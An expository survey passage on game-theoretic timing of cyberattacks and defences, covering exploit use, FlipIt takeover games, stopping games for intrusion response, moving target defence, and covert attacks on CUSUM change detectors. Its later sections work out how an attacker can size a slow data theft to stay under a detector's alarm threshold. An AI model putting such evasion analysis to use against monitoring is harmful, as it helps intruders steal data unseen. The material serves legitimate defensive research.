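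These benchmarks describe the early 2010s. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes someone who knew only roughly what a new flaw was about, used AI agents to find the exploit, and could have found it long before the public patch. This is a single anecdote, but *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) also reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says that governments that stockpile exploits may have fewer to rely on as a result. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the United States must change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive operations.

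Axelrod and Iliev had predicted, in their analysis of the market for exploits, that a more intensive search for flaws would lower persistence. Attackers would then use their exploits sooner and at lower stakes, and each exploit would be worth less. Faster discovery could also reduce stealth, if the first victims' reports are enough for others to find the flaw. Lower stealth alone would make attackers more patient. But if both halve in the die example, persistence from 0.8 to 0.4 and stealth from 0.4 to 0.2, the fall in persistence has the larger effect, and the attacker should strike whatever the stakes.

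### Strike at once or never

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that the stakes are too vague to measure, since every situation seems high-stakes in a polarised political climate. They add that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's. They also want an explicit term for the losses that follow discovery, such as the damage to German-American relations over the alleged bugging of Angela Merkel's phone.

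The model's threshold does give a time to attack, contrary to their remaining complaint. "The first period with stakes of 3 or more" is a stopping time. A date fixed in advance would ignore everything the attacker learns before then.

In Paulson and Griffin's own model, the attacker gains G in every period until the target discovers the operation, and then loses L in every later period. When both amounts are constant, striking at once is worth

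G/(1 − wS) − L × [ w/(1 − w) − wS/(1 − wS) ].

The values chosen for Stuxnet are S = 0.8, w = 0.9, G = 5 and L = 2. These give gains of 17.9 and losses of 12.9, for a net value of 5.0. With L = 3, the losses would be 19.3 and the net value would be negative.

Waiting τ periods multiplies the net value of an attack by (wP)^τ, because the exploit must survive that long and every gain and loss comes later. Waiting therefore shrinks a positive value, so the attacker should strike at once if the net value is positive and never strike if it is negative.

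Paulson and Griffin reach the same conclusion from a slightly different formula. They weight only the first gain by the probability that the exploit survives until the strike, so an attacker in their model could make later gains or losses from an exploit that had already stopped working. Correcting this does not change the result for constant gains and losses.

### Choosing the moment in hindsight

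Paulson and Griffin then let the gain vary as a random walk, equally likely to rise or fall by a fixed amount in each period. They simulated 10,000 paths with P = 0.8, S = 0.2, w = 0.9 and L = 1. For each path, they calculated the value of striking at each step over a ten-step horizon and recorded the best step. This was usually the last step when the gain moved by 5 at a time, and usually around step 1 when it moved by 50. They concluded that uncertainty about future gains favours an early strike.

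The method picks the best moment after seeing the whole path, which no stopping time can do. Suppose an exploit works once and never expires, and its gain is 10 today and either 15 or 5 tomorrow, with equal probability. An attacker choosing with hindsight would take 15 half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 12.5. An attacker that can't see tomorrow's gain in advance gets 10 on average, whether it strikes today or waits.

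The simulation, as described, also doesn't let the attacker choose never to strike. When the gain is too small to cover the later losses, striking at the last step looks best because it postpones the losses longest. This may explain the result for small movements.

An attacker who cannot see the future may reach the opposite conclusion about uncertainty. With the same parameters and the corrected formula, striking at a gain of g is worth 1.22g − 8.78, because the expected future gain equals the present gain. Striking at a gain of 20 is therefore worth 15.6.

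- If the gain moves by 50, the attacker can wait one period and strike only if it rises to 70. The strike would then be worth 76.6. Multiplying by the chance of a rise, the persistence and the discount rate gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 76.6 = 27.6, so waiting is better.
- If the gain moves by 5, waiting is worth only 11.2, so the attacker should strike at once.

Larger movements make waiting more valuable here because the attacker can strike after a rise and hold back after a fall.

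### Hidden takeovers

Many attacks involve more than one strike. An attacker may take over a server, lose it when the defender reinstalls the software, and later break in again. In *FlipIt*, a game by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), neither side sees who is in control.

The defender and the attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a server, a password or an encryption key. Either can move at any time, at a cost, and whoever moved last is in control. The defender might move by changing a password, and the attacker by breaking in. A player can find out who was in control only by moving, so it may waste a move when it is already in control. Each player's benefit is the fraction of time it is in control, minus the average cost of its moves per unit of time.

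In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals, each starting at a random time. Suppose the defender cleans a server every 10 days and the attacker breaks in every 20. A break-in is equally likely to come at any point between two cleanings, so the attacker keeps control for five days on average. With one break-in every 20 days, the attacker is in control a quarter of the time.

In general, if the defender moves every d days and the attacker every a days, the attacker's share of the time is

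d/(2a) if the defender moves at least as often, and 1 − a/(2d) if the attacker does.

If the defender cleaned the server only every 40 days, the attacker's share would rise to three quarters.

Now suppose we count each cleaning as a loss to the defender equal to one day of control, and each break-in as a loss to the attacker equal to three. If the defender moves every 10 days and the attacker every 20, the defender's benefit is 0.75 − 1/10 = 0.65 and the attacker's is 0.25 − 3/20 = 0.10. The attacker could raise its benefit to 0.23 by breaking in about every 7.7 days.

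The defender can respond by cleaning more often. If cleanings are d days apart, a break-in at a random point between them lasts d/2 days on average. When d is below 6, this is less than the three days of control needed to justify a break-in, so the attacker's best response is to give up. The defender then has full control and a benefit of almost 0.83.

In the Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing only its own rate, the defender cleans every 6 days and the attacker breaks in every 18. The attacker's benefit is zero and the defender's is 0.67. A defender who can commit to and announce a slightly faster schedule therefore does better than in the equilibrium. Cleaning that takes little effort makes this possible, which is why van Dijk and colleagues recommend virtual machines that are easy to rebuild.

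### From a stopping rule to a schedule

A stopping time can depend only on what a player has observed. A player who observes only the passage of time can schedule all its moves before the game starts, perhaps choosing some of the times at random. The defender with uninformative alerts in Hammar and Stadler's 2022 model also had only the time to act on, and closed the gateway after exactly 12 steps.

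Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015) show in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* that such a defender need not randomise against an attacker whose policy is fixed. The payoff of a random cleaning schedule is the average payoff of the schedules it might produce, so at least one of those schedules does at least as well as the random one. If the attacker's waiting times are independent draws from one distribution, cleaning at regular intervals is a best response.

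Cleaning at regular intervals shortens an intruder's average stay, because an intruder is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one. If cleanings are ten days apart, an intruder who arrives at a random moment stays for five days on average. If the gaps are 5 or 15 days with equal probability, the average gap is still ten days, but the average stay rises to 6.25 days. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that regular moves with a random start beat independent random gaps with the same average length, if the opponent also moves without feedback.

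Defenders have often gone months without noticing an intrusion. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) examined 150 malware and hacking incidents up to 2016 with exact discovery times on record. Discovery took 198 days on average, although defenders found about a third of the intrusions within 60 days. They also extended a periodic game like FlipIt to include the time needed to break in, detect an intrusion and restore the system.

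### An insider on the defender's side

Regular cleaning does not stop an employee who leaks data while the defender is in control. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds such an insider to the periodic game. The insider may steal for gain, leak by accident or take the attacker's bribes, and the defender knows only the probability of each.

If the insider takes a share γ of the resource, the defender's equilibrium benefit is 1 − γ − C_D/C_A when the defender moves more often than the attacker, and zero otherwise. C_D and C_A are the costs of a defender's and an attacker's move. With the costs of 1 and 3 from above, an insider who accidentally leaks 30 per cent of the resource reduces the benefit from 0.67 to 0.37. The defender still cleans every 6 days, but the attacker now breaks in every 12.6 days instead of every 18.

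Jiao and colleagues compared a policy that allows for all three types of insider with policies designed for only one type. They ran four experiments of 36 simulations each on rented cloud servers while the insider's type changed. The defender's total benefit per experiment was 8.3 to 8.7 with the general policy and 5.3 to 5.8 with the specialised ones.

The comparison is weak evidence about the defender's policy, however, because Jiao and colleagues changed the attacker's policy along with it. With the costs they used, their formulas give the defender the same rate under every policy. Only the attacker's rate differs, and it is lowest under the general policy. The defender therefore benefits more under that policy because it faces fewer attacks. This also explains why the general policy outperformed the specialised policies even when they matched the insider's type every time.

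### Opponents who learn the schedule

A regular schedule is a poor defence against an attacker who can discover it. For example, someone with a stolen password can try it from time to time and notice when it stops working. Van Dijk and colleagues consider an attacker who learns when the defender last moved each time it makes its own move. Against regular cleaning, this attacker soon knows the date of every future cleaning and breaks in immediately after each one. With the costs above, cleaning every 6 days no longer drives the attacker away. The defender has to clean more often than every 3 days, which lowers its benefit from 0.83 to 0.67.

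The defender can instead make its moves unpredictable by drawing each gap from an exponential distribution. The chance of a cleaning in the next hour is then the same no matter when the last one happened, so knowing that date doesn't help the attacker. At these costs, this strategy gives the same benefit of 0.67. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues got a higher benefit by combining a fixed wait with a random one. For the same cost ratio, their best version waits 3.6 days plus a random time averaging 1.7 days, for a benefit of 0.81.

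A defender can learn as well. The defender in *When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) does not know how long break-ins take and gets information only when it resets the system. If the attacker succeeded before the reset, the defender learns how long the break-in took. If not, it learns only that the break-in would have taken longer. A long interval therefore also shows what would have happened with any shorter one. Their algorithm keeps trying the longest interval still under consideration and discards intervals that are clearly worse than others. It needs many break-ins to learn from, so they propose it for services such as Facebook, which can pool data from thousands of users.

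People find this kind of timing hard. In experiments cited in *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, human players struggled to find the best moves against computer opponents.

In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) used reinforcement learning instead. Their player starts without knowing the opponent's policy, and each time it moves, it learns when the opponent last moved. They proved that one version of the algorithm eventually learns to move right after an opponent who moves at regular intervals.

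Against an opponent that moves at regular intervals, QFlip's average benefit was 5 to 50 per cent higher than that of a "greedy" policy from van Dijk and colleagues, for all but the highest move costs. Against uniformly distributed gaps between moves, it was 15 per cent higher. The greedy policy knows the distribution of the gaps between the opponent's moves and maximises the benefit up to its own next move. It does badly against regular moves because it sometimes stops playing after its first informed move, when the opponent's next move is too close to justify the cost.

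QFlip needed at least 8,000 time steps to come close to the best possible benefit against an opponent who moved every 50 steps, or 160 of the opponent's moves. Against a defender who cleaned a server every ten days, learning would take more than four years. Oakley and Oprea's opponents also never change their policy, while a defender who noticed a break-in after every cleaning could change the schedule long before then.

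## What happens when attacker and defender each choose their moment?

In FlipIt, both players choose when to move but see almost nothing between moves. In Hammar and Stadler's earlier models, the defender sees alerts, but intrusions start at random. An attacker who knows how the defender reacts to alerts can instead enter when a response is unlikely and leave when one is due. Each side's best time to act then depends on the other's policy, which makes the problem a *stopping game*.

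### Dynkin's game

E. Dynkin published the first such game in 1969. Two players watch a random process, and either can end the game at any time. De Angelis, Palczewski and Smith (2025), in *Martingale theory for Dynkin games with asymmetric information*, give its general form. When the game ends, one player pays the other an amount that depends on who stopped:

- f if the payer stopped first,
- g if the receiver stopped first,
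- h if both stopped at once.

These amounts change over time, but f is always at least h, and h is always at least g. So each player would rather the other stopped first. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss.

If both players see everything, the Bellman equation needs only a small change. Let E be the expected payment if both wait one more step. The value of the game is then

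V = min( f, max( g, E ) ).

Suppose f is 6 and g is 2. If E is 8, the payer stops and pays 6. If E is 1, the receiver stops and takes 2. If E is between 2 and 6, both wait. Each player can announce this rule in advance without losing anything.

Announcing a rule can put a player at a disadvantage when the players have different information. De Angelis and colleagues cite simple games of this kind in which no pair of ordinary stopping times is an equilibrium. Under mild conditions, an equilibrium exists if the players may use *randomised stopping times*. A player using one has a formula for the probability of having stopped by each step. The player draws a secret number Z between 0 and 1 at the start and stops at the first step where that probability exceeds Z. For example, a player who stops with probability 1/21 in each step has stopped by step n with probability 1 − (20/21)ⁿ. If Z is 0.3,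 this player stops at step 8. The opponent may know the formula but does not know Z.

Randomising when to stop also protects a player's private information. In *Dynkin games with incomplete and asymmetric information* (2018), both players watch the same noisy signal, but only one knows its underlying trend. The other learns about the trend from the signal and from seeing that the informed player has not stopped yet, so the informed player has to allow for what its waiting reveals.

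Intrusion detection more closely resembles the game in *Playing with ghosts in a Dynkin game* (De Angelis and Ekström, 2019). Each player wants to act before its competitor but does not know whether a competitor exists, and its belief that one exists depends on both players' policies. Games with private information remain difficult, and *A Dynkin Game with Independent Processes and Incomplete Information* (2023) notes that there are very few results about them.

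### An intruder who can leave

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) models intrusion response as a stopping game. The attacker can stop twice, first to begin an intrusion and then to end it. The defender can stop up to L times, and each stop triggers the next response in a fixed order that ends with blocking the gateway. At each step, both sides choose simultaneously whether to stop.

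The defender again sees only alerts. The attacker also sees the hidden state and all past responses, so it can calculate the defender's belief. Few real attackers know this much, but a policy that works against this attacker also works against attackers who know less.

With l responses left, the defender's rewards in the experiments are:

| Situation | Defender responds | Defender waits |
|---|---|---|
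| No intrusion | −2/l | 0 |
| Intrusion, attacker stays | 20/l | −1 |
| Intrusion, attacker leaves | 0 | 0 |

The attacker's rewards are the negatives of the defender's, and both sides discount later rewards by 1 per cent per step. Unlike in Dynkin's game, each side wants to act first once an intrusion is under way, because the defender earns 20/l by responding before the attacker leaves, and the attacker loses nothing by leaving first.

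The game ends when the attacker leaves or the defender uses its last response. Earlier responses can also end an intrusion after a delay, with probability 1/(2l) in each step, where l is the number of responses left. This probability rises from 1/14 with seven responses left to 1/2 with one left. Under this formula, an intrusion can end by itself before the defender has responded.

### A belief about the attacker's choices

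Because the attacker now decides when an intrusion starts, the defender needs the attacker's policy to update its belief. Write u for the probability that an attacker outside the network starts an intrusion in this step, v for the probability that one inside leaves, and φ for the probability that earlier responses end the intrusion. If the game is still running after the step, the two possibilities have the weights

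intrusion: b(1 − v)(1 − φ) + (1 − b)u

no intrusion: (1 − b)(1 − u).

The belief before the new alerts is the first weight divided by the sum of both weights. This belief is then updated on the alerts with Bayes' rule, as before. Setting v and φ to zero and u to the fixed probability p gives the old update.

The same alerts can now lead to different beliefs, depending on the attacker's policy. Suppose the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way is 0, and the next observation has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the attacker starts with probability 0.01, the new belief is 0.048. If the attacker starts with probability 0.2, it is 0.56. A real defender does not know the attacker's policy and has to assume one to calculate the belief.

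The game ends when an intruder leaves, so the defender also learns from the fact that it is still running. Suppose the defender believes an intruder is present with probability 0.5, an intruder would leave in the next step with probability 0.5, and no new intrusion can start. If the game is still running after that step, the defender's belief falls to 1/3 before any alert arrives. Real intruders do not announce their departure, so a real defender would not get this information.

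### Thresholds on both sides

The main theorem of Hammar and Stadler has three parts:

- **Equilibrium.** The game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies, which may choose actions at random.
- **The defender.** If the alerts satisfy TP2, then against any fixed attacker policy the defender has a best response of the same form as in 2022, with belief thresholds that are no higher when more responses are left.
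- **The attacker.** Suppose the defender's probability of responding never falls as its belief rises, and is 1 when it is certain of an intrusion. The attacker then has a best response with two thresholds on that probability for each l. An attacker outside holds off when the probability is at or above the first threshold. An attacker inside leaves when it is at or above the second.

The rewards show why the attacker cares about the defender's probability of responding. Call this probability q. By staying one more step, an intruder gains 1 if the defender waits and loses 20/l if it responds. On average, the step is worth

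(1 − q) − 20q/l,

which is positive when q is below l/(l + 20). With seven responses left, an intruder should therefore stay as long as q is below 26 per cent. With one left, the limit is 4.8 per cent. An intruder may stay at somewhat higher probabilities if it expects the defender to become less suspicious, because leaving ends the game and gives up all later gains.

An attacker that has not yet entered has a different reason to wait. While it waits, a suspicious defender may waste responses on false alarms, and each wasted response benefits the attacker. If the attacker enters instead, it may have to leave almost at once.

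Hammar restates the third part in his thesis, which includes a revised version of the paper. In this version, the attacker's thresholds apply directly to the defender's belief, assuming that the defender also uses thresholds and that the attacker always starts when the belief is zero. The attacker's threshold for leaving is never below the defender's threshold for responding. When the belief is below the defender's threshold, the defender is certain to wait, so the attacker can gain 1 and decide again in the next step.

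### Why a fixed threshold can be exploited

Suppose the defender responds exactly when its belief reaches 0.5. The attacker can calculate the belief, so it can stay while the belief is 0.49 and leave in the step when it reaches 0.5. The defender's response in that step earns zero because the attacker is leaving, so this defender never earns the reward for catching an intruder. The attacker gains 1 for every step below the threshold.

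A game of a single step shows what the defender should do instead. Take the rewards above with one response left, and let x be the probability that an intruder stays. At belief b, the defender's expected reward is 20bx − 2(1 − b) for responding and −bx for waiting. The two are equal when

x = 2(1 − b)/(21b).

The intruder is indifferent between staying and leaving when the defender responds with probability 1/21. If both use these probabilities, neither can gain by changing, so this is the equilibrium whenever x is at most 1, which requires a belief of at least 2/23, or about 0.087. At lower beliefs, the intruder always stays and the defender always waits.

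| Belief | Defender responds with probability | Intruder stays with probability | Defender's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | −0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.286 | −0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.095 | −0.048 |
| 0.9 | 0.048 | 0.011 | −0.010 |

At a belief of 0.5, the defender responds in about one case in 21, and this small risk is enough to make most intruders leave. A defender who always responded here would lose 1 on average, because all intruders would leave and half of the responses would be false alarms, while a defender who never responded would lose 0.5.

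The example also shows that a threshold can be a best response without being part of an equilibrium. Against an intruder who stays with the probabilities in the table, the defender does equally well by responding or waiting at any belief above 2/23, so a fixed threshold at 2/23 is one of its best responses, as the theorem implies. But if the defender adopted that threshold, intruders would always leave at higher beliefs, and the defender would then do better by never responding there.

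Randomness matters because the defender cannot see whether an intrusion is under way. Hammar and Stadler construct an equilibrium without randomness for a defender who always knows. In this equilibrium, the defender responds to every intrusion at once, so the attacker never starts one.

### Learning the equilibrium by playing against past opponents

Finding an exact equilibrium is impractical for most games with hidden states. Letting the two sides take turns finding a best response is a natural shortcut, but it can cycle without reaching an equilibrium. In the one-step game at a belief of 0.5, if the defender always responds, every intruder leaves. The defender then does best to wait, so intruders stay, and the defender goes back to responding.

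*Fictitious play* breaks the circle by having each player respond to the opponent's whole past. Hammar and Stadler adapted it to their game under the name Threshold Fictitious Self-Play (T-FP). Each round has three stages:

1. The defender learns a set of L thresholds that does well against the attacker's current policy.
2. The attacker learns 2L thresholds against the defender's current policy, L for starting and L for leaving.
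3. Each player adds its new thresholds to a collection of all those it has learned so far. Its policy for the next round draws at random from this collection.

A collection of sharp thresholds produces a random policy. If the defender has learned thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it responds a quarter of the time at a belief of 0.3 and half the time at 0.5.

T-FP learns the thresholds with the same gradient method as the 2022 experiment, taking 50 gradient steps for each best response. Fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game if every best response is exact. The gradient method does not guarantee exact best responses, so Hammar and Stadler also measured how far the learned policies were from an equilibrium.

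*Exploitability* is the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best response against the other's current policy. It is zero at an equilibrium, and T-FP stops when it falls to 0.2 or less. The best responses in this calculation are also approximate, so the true exploitability may be higher.

### Seven responses against an adaptive attacker

The experiment used an emulation like the one from 2022, but with seven responses instead of three. The four new responses came between blacklisting addresses and blocking the gateway. They dropped traffic that triggered alerts, one priority level at a time, starting with the lowest. During an intrusion, the attacker ran commands drawn at random from a list of 25 scans, password-guessing attacks and exploits.

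Hammar and Stadler measured alerts over 23,000 steps of 30 seconds, or about eight days. They combined the alerts in each step into one number, giving more weight to higher-priority alerts, and used the measurements to simulate the game. They ran T-FP for 500 rounds and repeated the training with four random seeds. One run took about five hours, and the tests in the emulation took another twelve.

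Exploitability fell to a small value within about 100 rounds. T-FP converged much faster than neural fictitious self-play, a general method that trains neural networks without using the thresholds. T-FP adjusts only seven numbers for the defender and 14 for the attacker.

They compared the learned policy with the two simple rules from 2022, one that responds to any alert and one based on the packets that Snort drops.

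| Defender | Average length of an intrusion | Client traffic blocked | Attacker traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 2 steps | Slightly more than Snort | Most |
| Snort rule | 3 steps | Least | Too little to stop the intrusion |
| Respond to any alert | Close to 0 | Most | Least |

The rule that responds to any alert looks excellent when judged by length alone, but it usually uses all seven responses before an intrusion begins. This is probably also why it can block the most client traffic and the least attacker traffic, since few attacks are left to block once the gateway is closed.

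As the attacker's policy changed during training, the rewards of both simple rules fell while the reward of the defender's learned policy rose. However, the attacker trained against the learned policy and never against Snort's rule. An attacker trained against Snort's rule might do even better against it, so the comparison may overstate how well that rule performs.

Intrusions lasted two steps on average instead of three, a difference of 30 seconds. This difference is harder to interpret, because an intrusion can end when the defender stops it or when the attacker leaves, and the average does not separate the two. In the equilibrium of the one-step game, most intruders leave by choice except at the lowest beliefs. A shorter intrusion is still better for the defender, even if the attacker ended it.

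In a zero-sum game, the defender need not guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind. Hammar notes that such a game may have several equilibria, but all give the defender the same expected reward. This depends on the attacker's gain being exactly the defender's loss, which is not the case when a thief steals data worth little to the thief but a great deal to its owner.

### The belief that suits the attacker best

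Hammar and Stadler also calculated the game's value to the defender at each belief. It is never positive, because an attacker can always avoid a loss by staying out or leaving. It is zero at a belief of 1, where the defender is certain to respond and an intruder therefore leaves at once. The value was lowest, and so best for the attacker, at a belief of about 0.25.

They explain this as a compromise. The attacker benefits when the defender is uncertain, which favors a belief near 0.5. But at that level the defender might use up its responses before the attacker can get in, so the attacker prefers a lower belief.

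The one-step game has the same shape. The defender's expected reward falls from 0 at a belief of 0 to −0.087 at a belief of 0.087, then rises back to 0 at a belief of 1. Below the turning point, the belief is too low for the defender to respond, and its expected losses grow with the chance that an intruder is already inside. Above it, the threat of a response makes intruders leave more often as the belief rises. The defender's expected reward is therefore lowest at the belief where it is about to start responding, which need not be near the point of greatest uncertainty.

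The figure of 0.25 is rough. With one response left, an intrusion ends with probability 1/2 per step even if the defender does nothing. A defender who always waits therefore loses at most 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.5), or 1.98, so the true value with one response left lies between −1.98 and 0 at every belief. Hammar and Stadler calculated the values with an approximation error of 4, about twice the width of that range. The general shape agrees with the theory, but the position of the lowest point could easily be wrong.

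### Do more responses make the defender quicker to act?

Under the theorem, a defender with more responses left has lower thresholds, and so should be at least as likely to respond at any given belief as one with fewer left. Yet in discussing a plot of the learned policies, Hammar and Stadler write that the theorem predicts a probability "decreasing with l", the number of responses left, and that the plot shows this. A plot in which the probability fell with l would contradict the theorem. Their sentence about the plot also appears in an earlier workshop version, *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022). Hammar's thesis keeps the theorem's ordering of the thresholds but omits the plot and the sentence.

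The one-step game is consistent with the theorem. At beliefs where the defender randomises, it responds with probability 1/21 if it has one response left and 7/27 if it has seven. A response made with seven left reduces an intruder's payoff by only 20/7, so the defender must respond with higher probability to have the same effect.

But the theorem's order can also fail, because this part of it relies on the 2022 proof and shares its gap. Suppose that only intrusions trigger alerts, in half of their steps, that the intruder never leaves, and that no new intrusion can start. At a belief of 0.13, the defender's expected rewards are:

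| Responses left | Respond now | Wait for an alert | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.68 | Respond |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.70 | Wait |

The thresholds are 0.12 with one response left and 0.14 with two, the reverse of the order in the theorem. The reversal comes from a quirk of the rewards, which give the defender 20/l for responding during an intrusion but nothing when an earlier response ends one. Half of all intrusions end in each step with one response left, compared with a quarter with two left, so the defender has to respond sooner with one left to collect its reward.

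The sentence about the plot is therefore wrong about what the theorem predicts, but learned policies could still behave as the sentence describes.

### When the defender can rebuild and carry on

Hammar and Stadler's game ends with the defender's last response. Many defenders can instead restore a system to a clean state and keep it running. *Moving target defence* repeatedly changes or rebuilds a system so that whatever an attacker has learned or gained soon becomes useless.

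*Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) models attack and defence timing as a game over control of one system. In each step, the attacker can probe the system and the defender can rebuild it, but either action reduces the payoff of the player who takes it. Each probe gives the attacker control with probability 1 − e^(−α), however many earlier probes have failed. If α is 0.1, one probe succeeds about 10 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds about 63 per cent of the time. Rebuilding always returns control to the defender, and whoever is in control earns 1 per step.

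The defender sees some of the probes but not whether they succeeded. The attacker knows who is in control and chooses its moves based on that and the defender's belief. The game is not zero-sum, because a charge for each side's moves is deducted from its own payoff and not added to the other's.

Datar and Dujardin show that the best responses again have thresholds. The defender rebuilds when its belief that the attacker is in control is high enough. An attacker who is not in control stops probing when that belief is high, because the defender would probably soon wipe out any gains.

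A simple case shows how often the defender would have to rebuild to make probing unprofitable. Suppose the defender rebuilds with probability r in every step, a probe succeeds with probability 0.1, and the attacker discounts later rewards by 10 per cent per step. Control is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − r)) to the attacker. A probe can lead to it only if the defender does not rebuild in the same step, so the probe is worth its cost only if the cost is below

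0.09(1 − r)/(1 − 0.9(1 − r)).

| Cost of a probe | Probing is unprofitable if the defender rebuilds in more than |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% of steps |
| 0.05 | 63% of steps |
| 0.1 | 44% of steps |

Datar and Dujardin found a similar pattern in simulations with three probing costs. At a probing cost of 0.01, the attacker's threshold did not change with the defender's rebuilding cost. At 0.05, the threshold was zero when the rebuilding cost was very low, so the attacker never probed, and it rose as the rebuilding cost increased. At 0.1, it stayed at zero over a wider range of rebuilding costs. The defender's threshold generally rose with the rebuilding cost.

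One explanation for the zero threshold is that a defender who can rebuild easily can rebuild often. But if the attacker never probes, the defender knows it is in control and has no reason to rebuild routinely. If the defender never rebuilds, probing may become worthwhile again. The prospect of a rebuild after the defender notices a probe can deter the attacker instead, though how well this works depends on how many probes the defender misses.

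The learning method does not guarantee that the reported thresholds are an equilibrium. In each round, a player improves its policy against the opponent's latest one, without keeping past policies as T-FP does. Such alternating updates can cycle without converging. Even if they converge, each player ends up with a single, slightly smoothed threshold, while an equilibrium may require much more randomness. Datar and Dujardin tested the method only in simulation.

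## Can an attacker who knows the detector stay hidden from it?

In the games so far, attackers choose when to act, but an intrusion always produces the same kind of alerts once it starts. A real intruder can also choose how much to do at a time. A thief can copy a database in an hour or over a year, and the slow copy is harder to tell from ordinary traffic. The logarithmic law for CUSUM's delay assumes that the attacker behaves the same way however the defender sets the detector, but an attacker who knows the setting can adapt to it.

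### A weak signal against CUSUM

The exact CUSUM formulas given earlier come from Ramtin and colleagues' continuous-time model, in which an attack adds a steady drift of m per unit of time to random noise. Over t units of time, the noise changes by zero on average, with a variance of t. The attacker chooses m knowing γ, the mean time to a false alarm that the defender requires.

With D = m²/2, the CUSUM statistic W rises by D per unit of time during the attack and falls by D without one. In both cases its variance grows by 2D per unit of time. Let w(y) be the mean time until the alarm when W is at y. As time passes, this remaining time must fall at the same rate on average, which gives

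D(w″ + w′) = −1 during an attack, and D(w″ − w′) = −1 without one.

At the threshold h, no time remains, so w(h) = 0. W cannot go below zero, so w′(0) = 0. The solutions have slopes −(1 − e⁻ʸ)/D for the delay and −(eʸ − 1)/D for the time to false alarm. Integrating each from 0 to h and using w(h) = 0 gives w(0), which matches the earlier formulas: a worst-case mean delay of (2/m²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1) and a mean time to false alarm of (2/m²)(eʰ − h − 1).

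Suppose the defender accepts one false alarm every 10,000 units of time. For a drift of 0.1, eʰ − h − 1 must equal 50, so h is 4.01 and the delay is 200 × 3.03, or 605. The last column is drift times delay, a crude measure of the harm done before the alarm.

| Drift | Threshold h | Mean delay | Drift × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.52 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 4.01 | 605 | 60 |
| 0.03 | 2.02 | 2,560 | 77 |
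| 0.01 | 0.86 | 5,640 | 56 |

If the unit of time is an hour and a company's hourly outgoing traffic has a standard deviation of one gigabyte, a thief who takes one gigabyte an hour steals 15 gigabytes before the alarm. A thief who takes 30 megabytes an hour steals 77 gigabytes over three and a half months. At 10 megabytes an hour, the theft lasts almost eight months but yields 56 gigabytes.

According to these formulas, the most harmful drift is about 3.3/√γ. The harm is then about 0.77√γ, and the delay is 23 per cent of γ. The attacker needs only a rough idea of γ, because a drift three times this size, or a third of it, still causes more than three quarters of the maximum harm.

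### What counts as covert

The delay cannot exceed γ if the defender uses the best detector, because a defender could ignore the signal and raise an alarm every γ units of time. This would satisfy the limit on false alarms and catch any attacker within γ. Against a drift of 0.01, CUSUM does only 44 per cent better than this fixed schedule.

Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker *covert* if the delay grows in proportion to γ. A covert attacker still sets off the alarm eventually, but the wait is comparable to the wait for a false alarm. Their theorem describes what happens as γ grows and the attacker weakens the drift in response:

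- If γm² grows without limit, the delay is approximately (2/m²) ln(γm²), and the attacker is not covert.
- If γm² approaches a positive constant, the delay approaches a fixed fraction of γ. For m = 1/√γ, this fraction is 0.56.
- If γm² approaches zero, the delay approaches γ itself.

In the third case the threshold h approaches 0 (the paper mistakenly gives the limit as 1). When h is small, eʰ − h − 1 and e⁻ʰ + h − 1 are both close to h²/2, so the alarm takes about as long to go off with an attacker as without one.

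The older law, ln γ/D, greatly overestimates the delay here. It gives 1,842 for a drift of 0.1, which is three times the true figure, and about 184,000 for a drift of 0.01, where the clock's delay would be only 10,000.

### Why the square root appears

Over γ units of time, noise typically moves the signal by about √γ, while a drift of m moves it by mγ. A drift of about 1/√γ therefore moves the signal about as far as noise does, and the defender has trouble telling the two apart. The total that an attacker can hide grows with √γ. If the defender makes false alarms 100 times rarer, from one in 10,000 units of time to one in a million, the harm rises only from 15 to 24 for an attacker with a drift of 1, but from 77 to about 770 for one who adapts.

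The same square-root limit applies to secret radio messages. Boulat Bash, Dennis Goeckel and Don Towsley showed in 2013 that a sender can hide a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of a noisy channel. Later work, including *LPD Communication* (2019) and *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026), connects covertness with change detection.

The formulas above are approximate for alert counts, which arrive in steps, because W jumps past the threshold. Ramtin and colleagues prove in their discrete-time paper that the formulas become exact as the attacker's distribution approaches the no-attack distribution, if the average jump past the threshold shrinks to zero. They verify this condition for Gaussian and exponential observations. In the Gaussian case, the attacker can also hide by adding variance instead of raising the average. The divergence is then about μ²/2 + σ⁴/4, where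 μ is the shift in the average and σ² is the added variance, and μ and σ² can each be as large as about 1/√γ.

That paper also lets harm depend on intensity in other ways, with harm per unit of time equal to D raised to a power between 0 and 1. For every such power, the worst attack keeps γD roughly constant. A power of one half corresponds to measuring harm as drift times delay.

A medium intensity does the most harm only within this range. If harm per unit of time grows with the square of the drift, the four attacks in the table do harm of 15, 6, 2.3 and 0.6, so the most intense attack is the worst. A spy who only needs to remain inside should choose the least intense attack.

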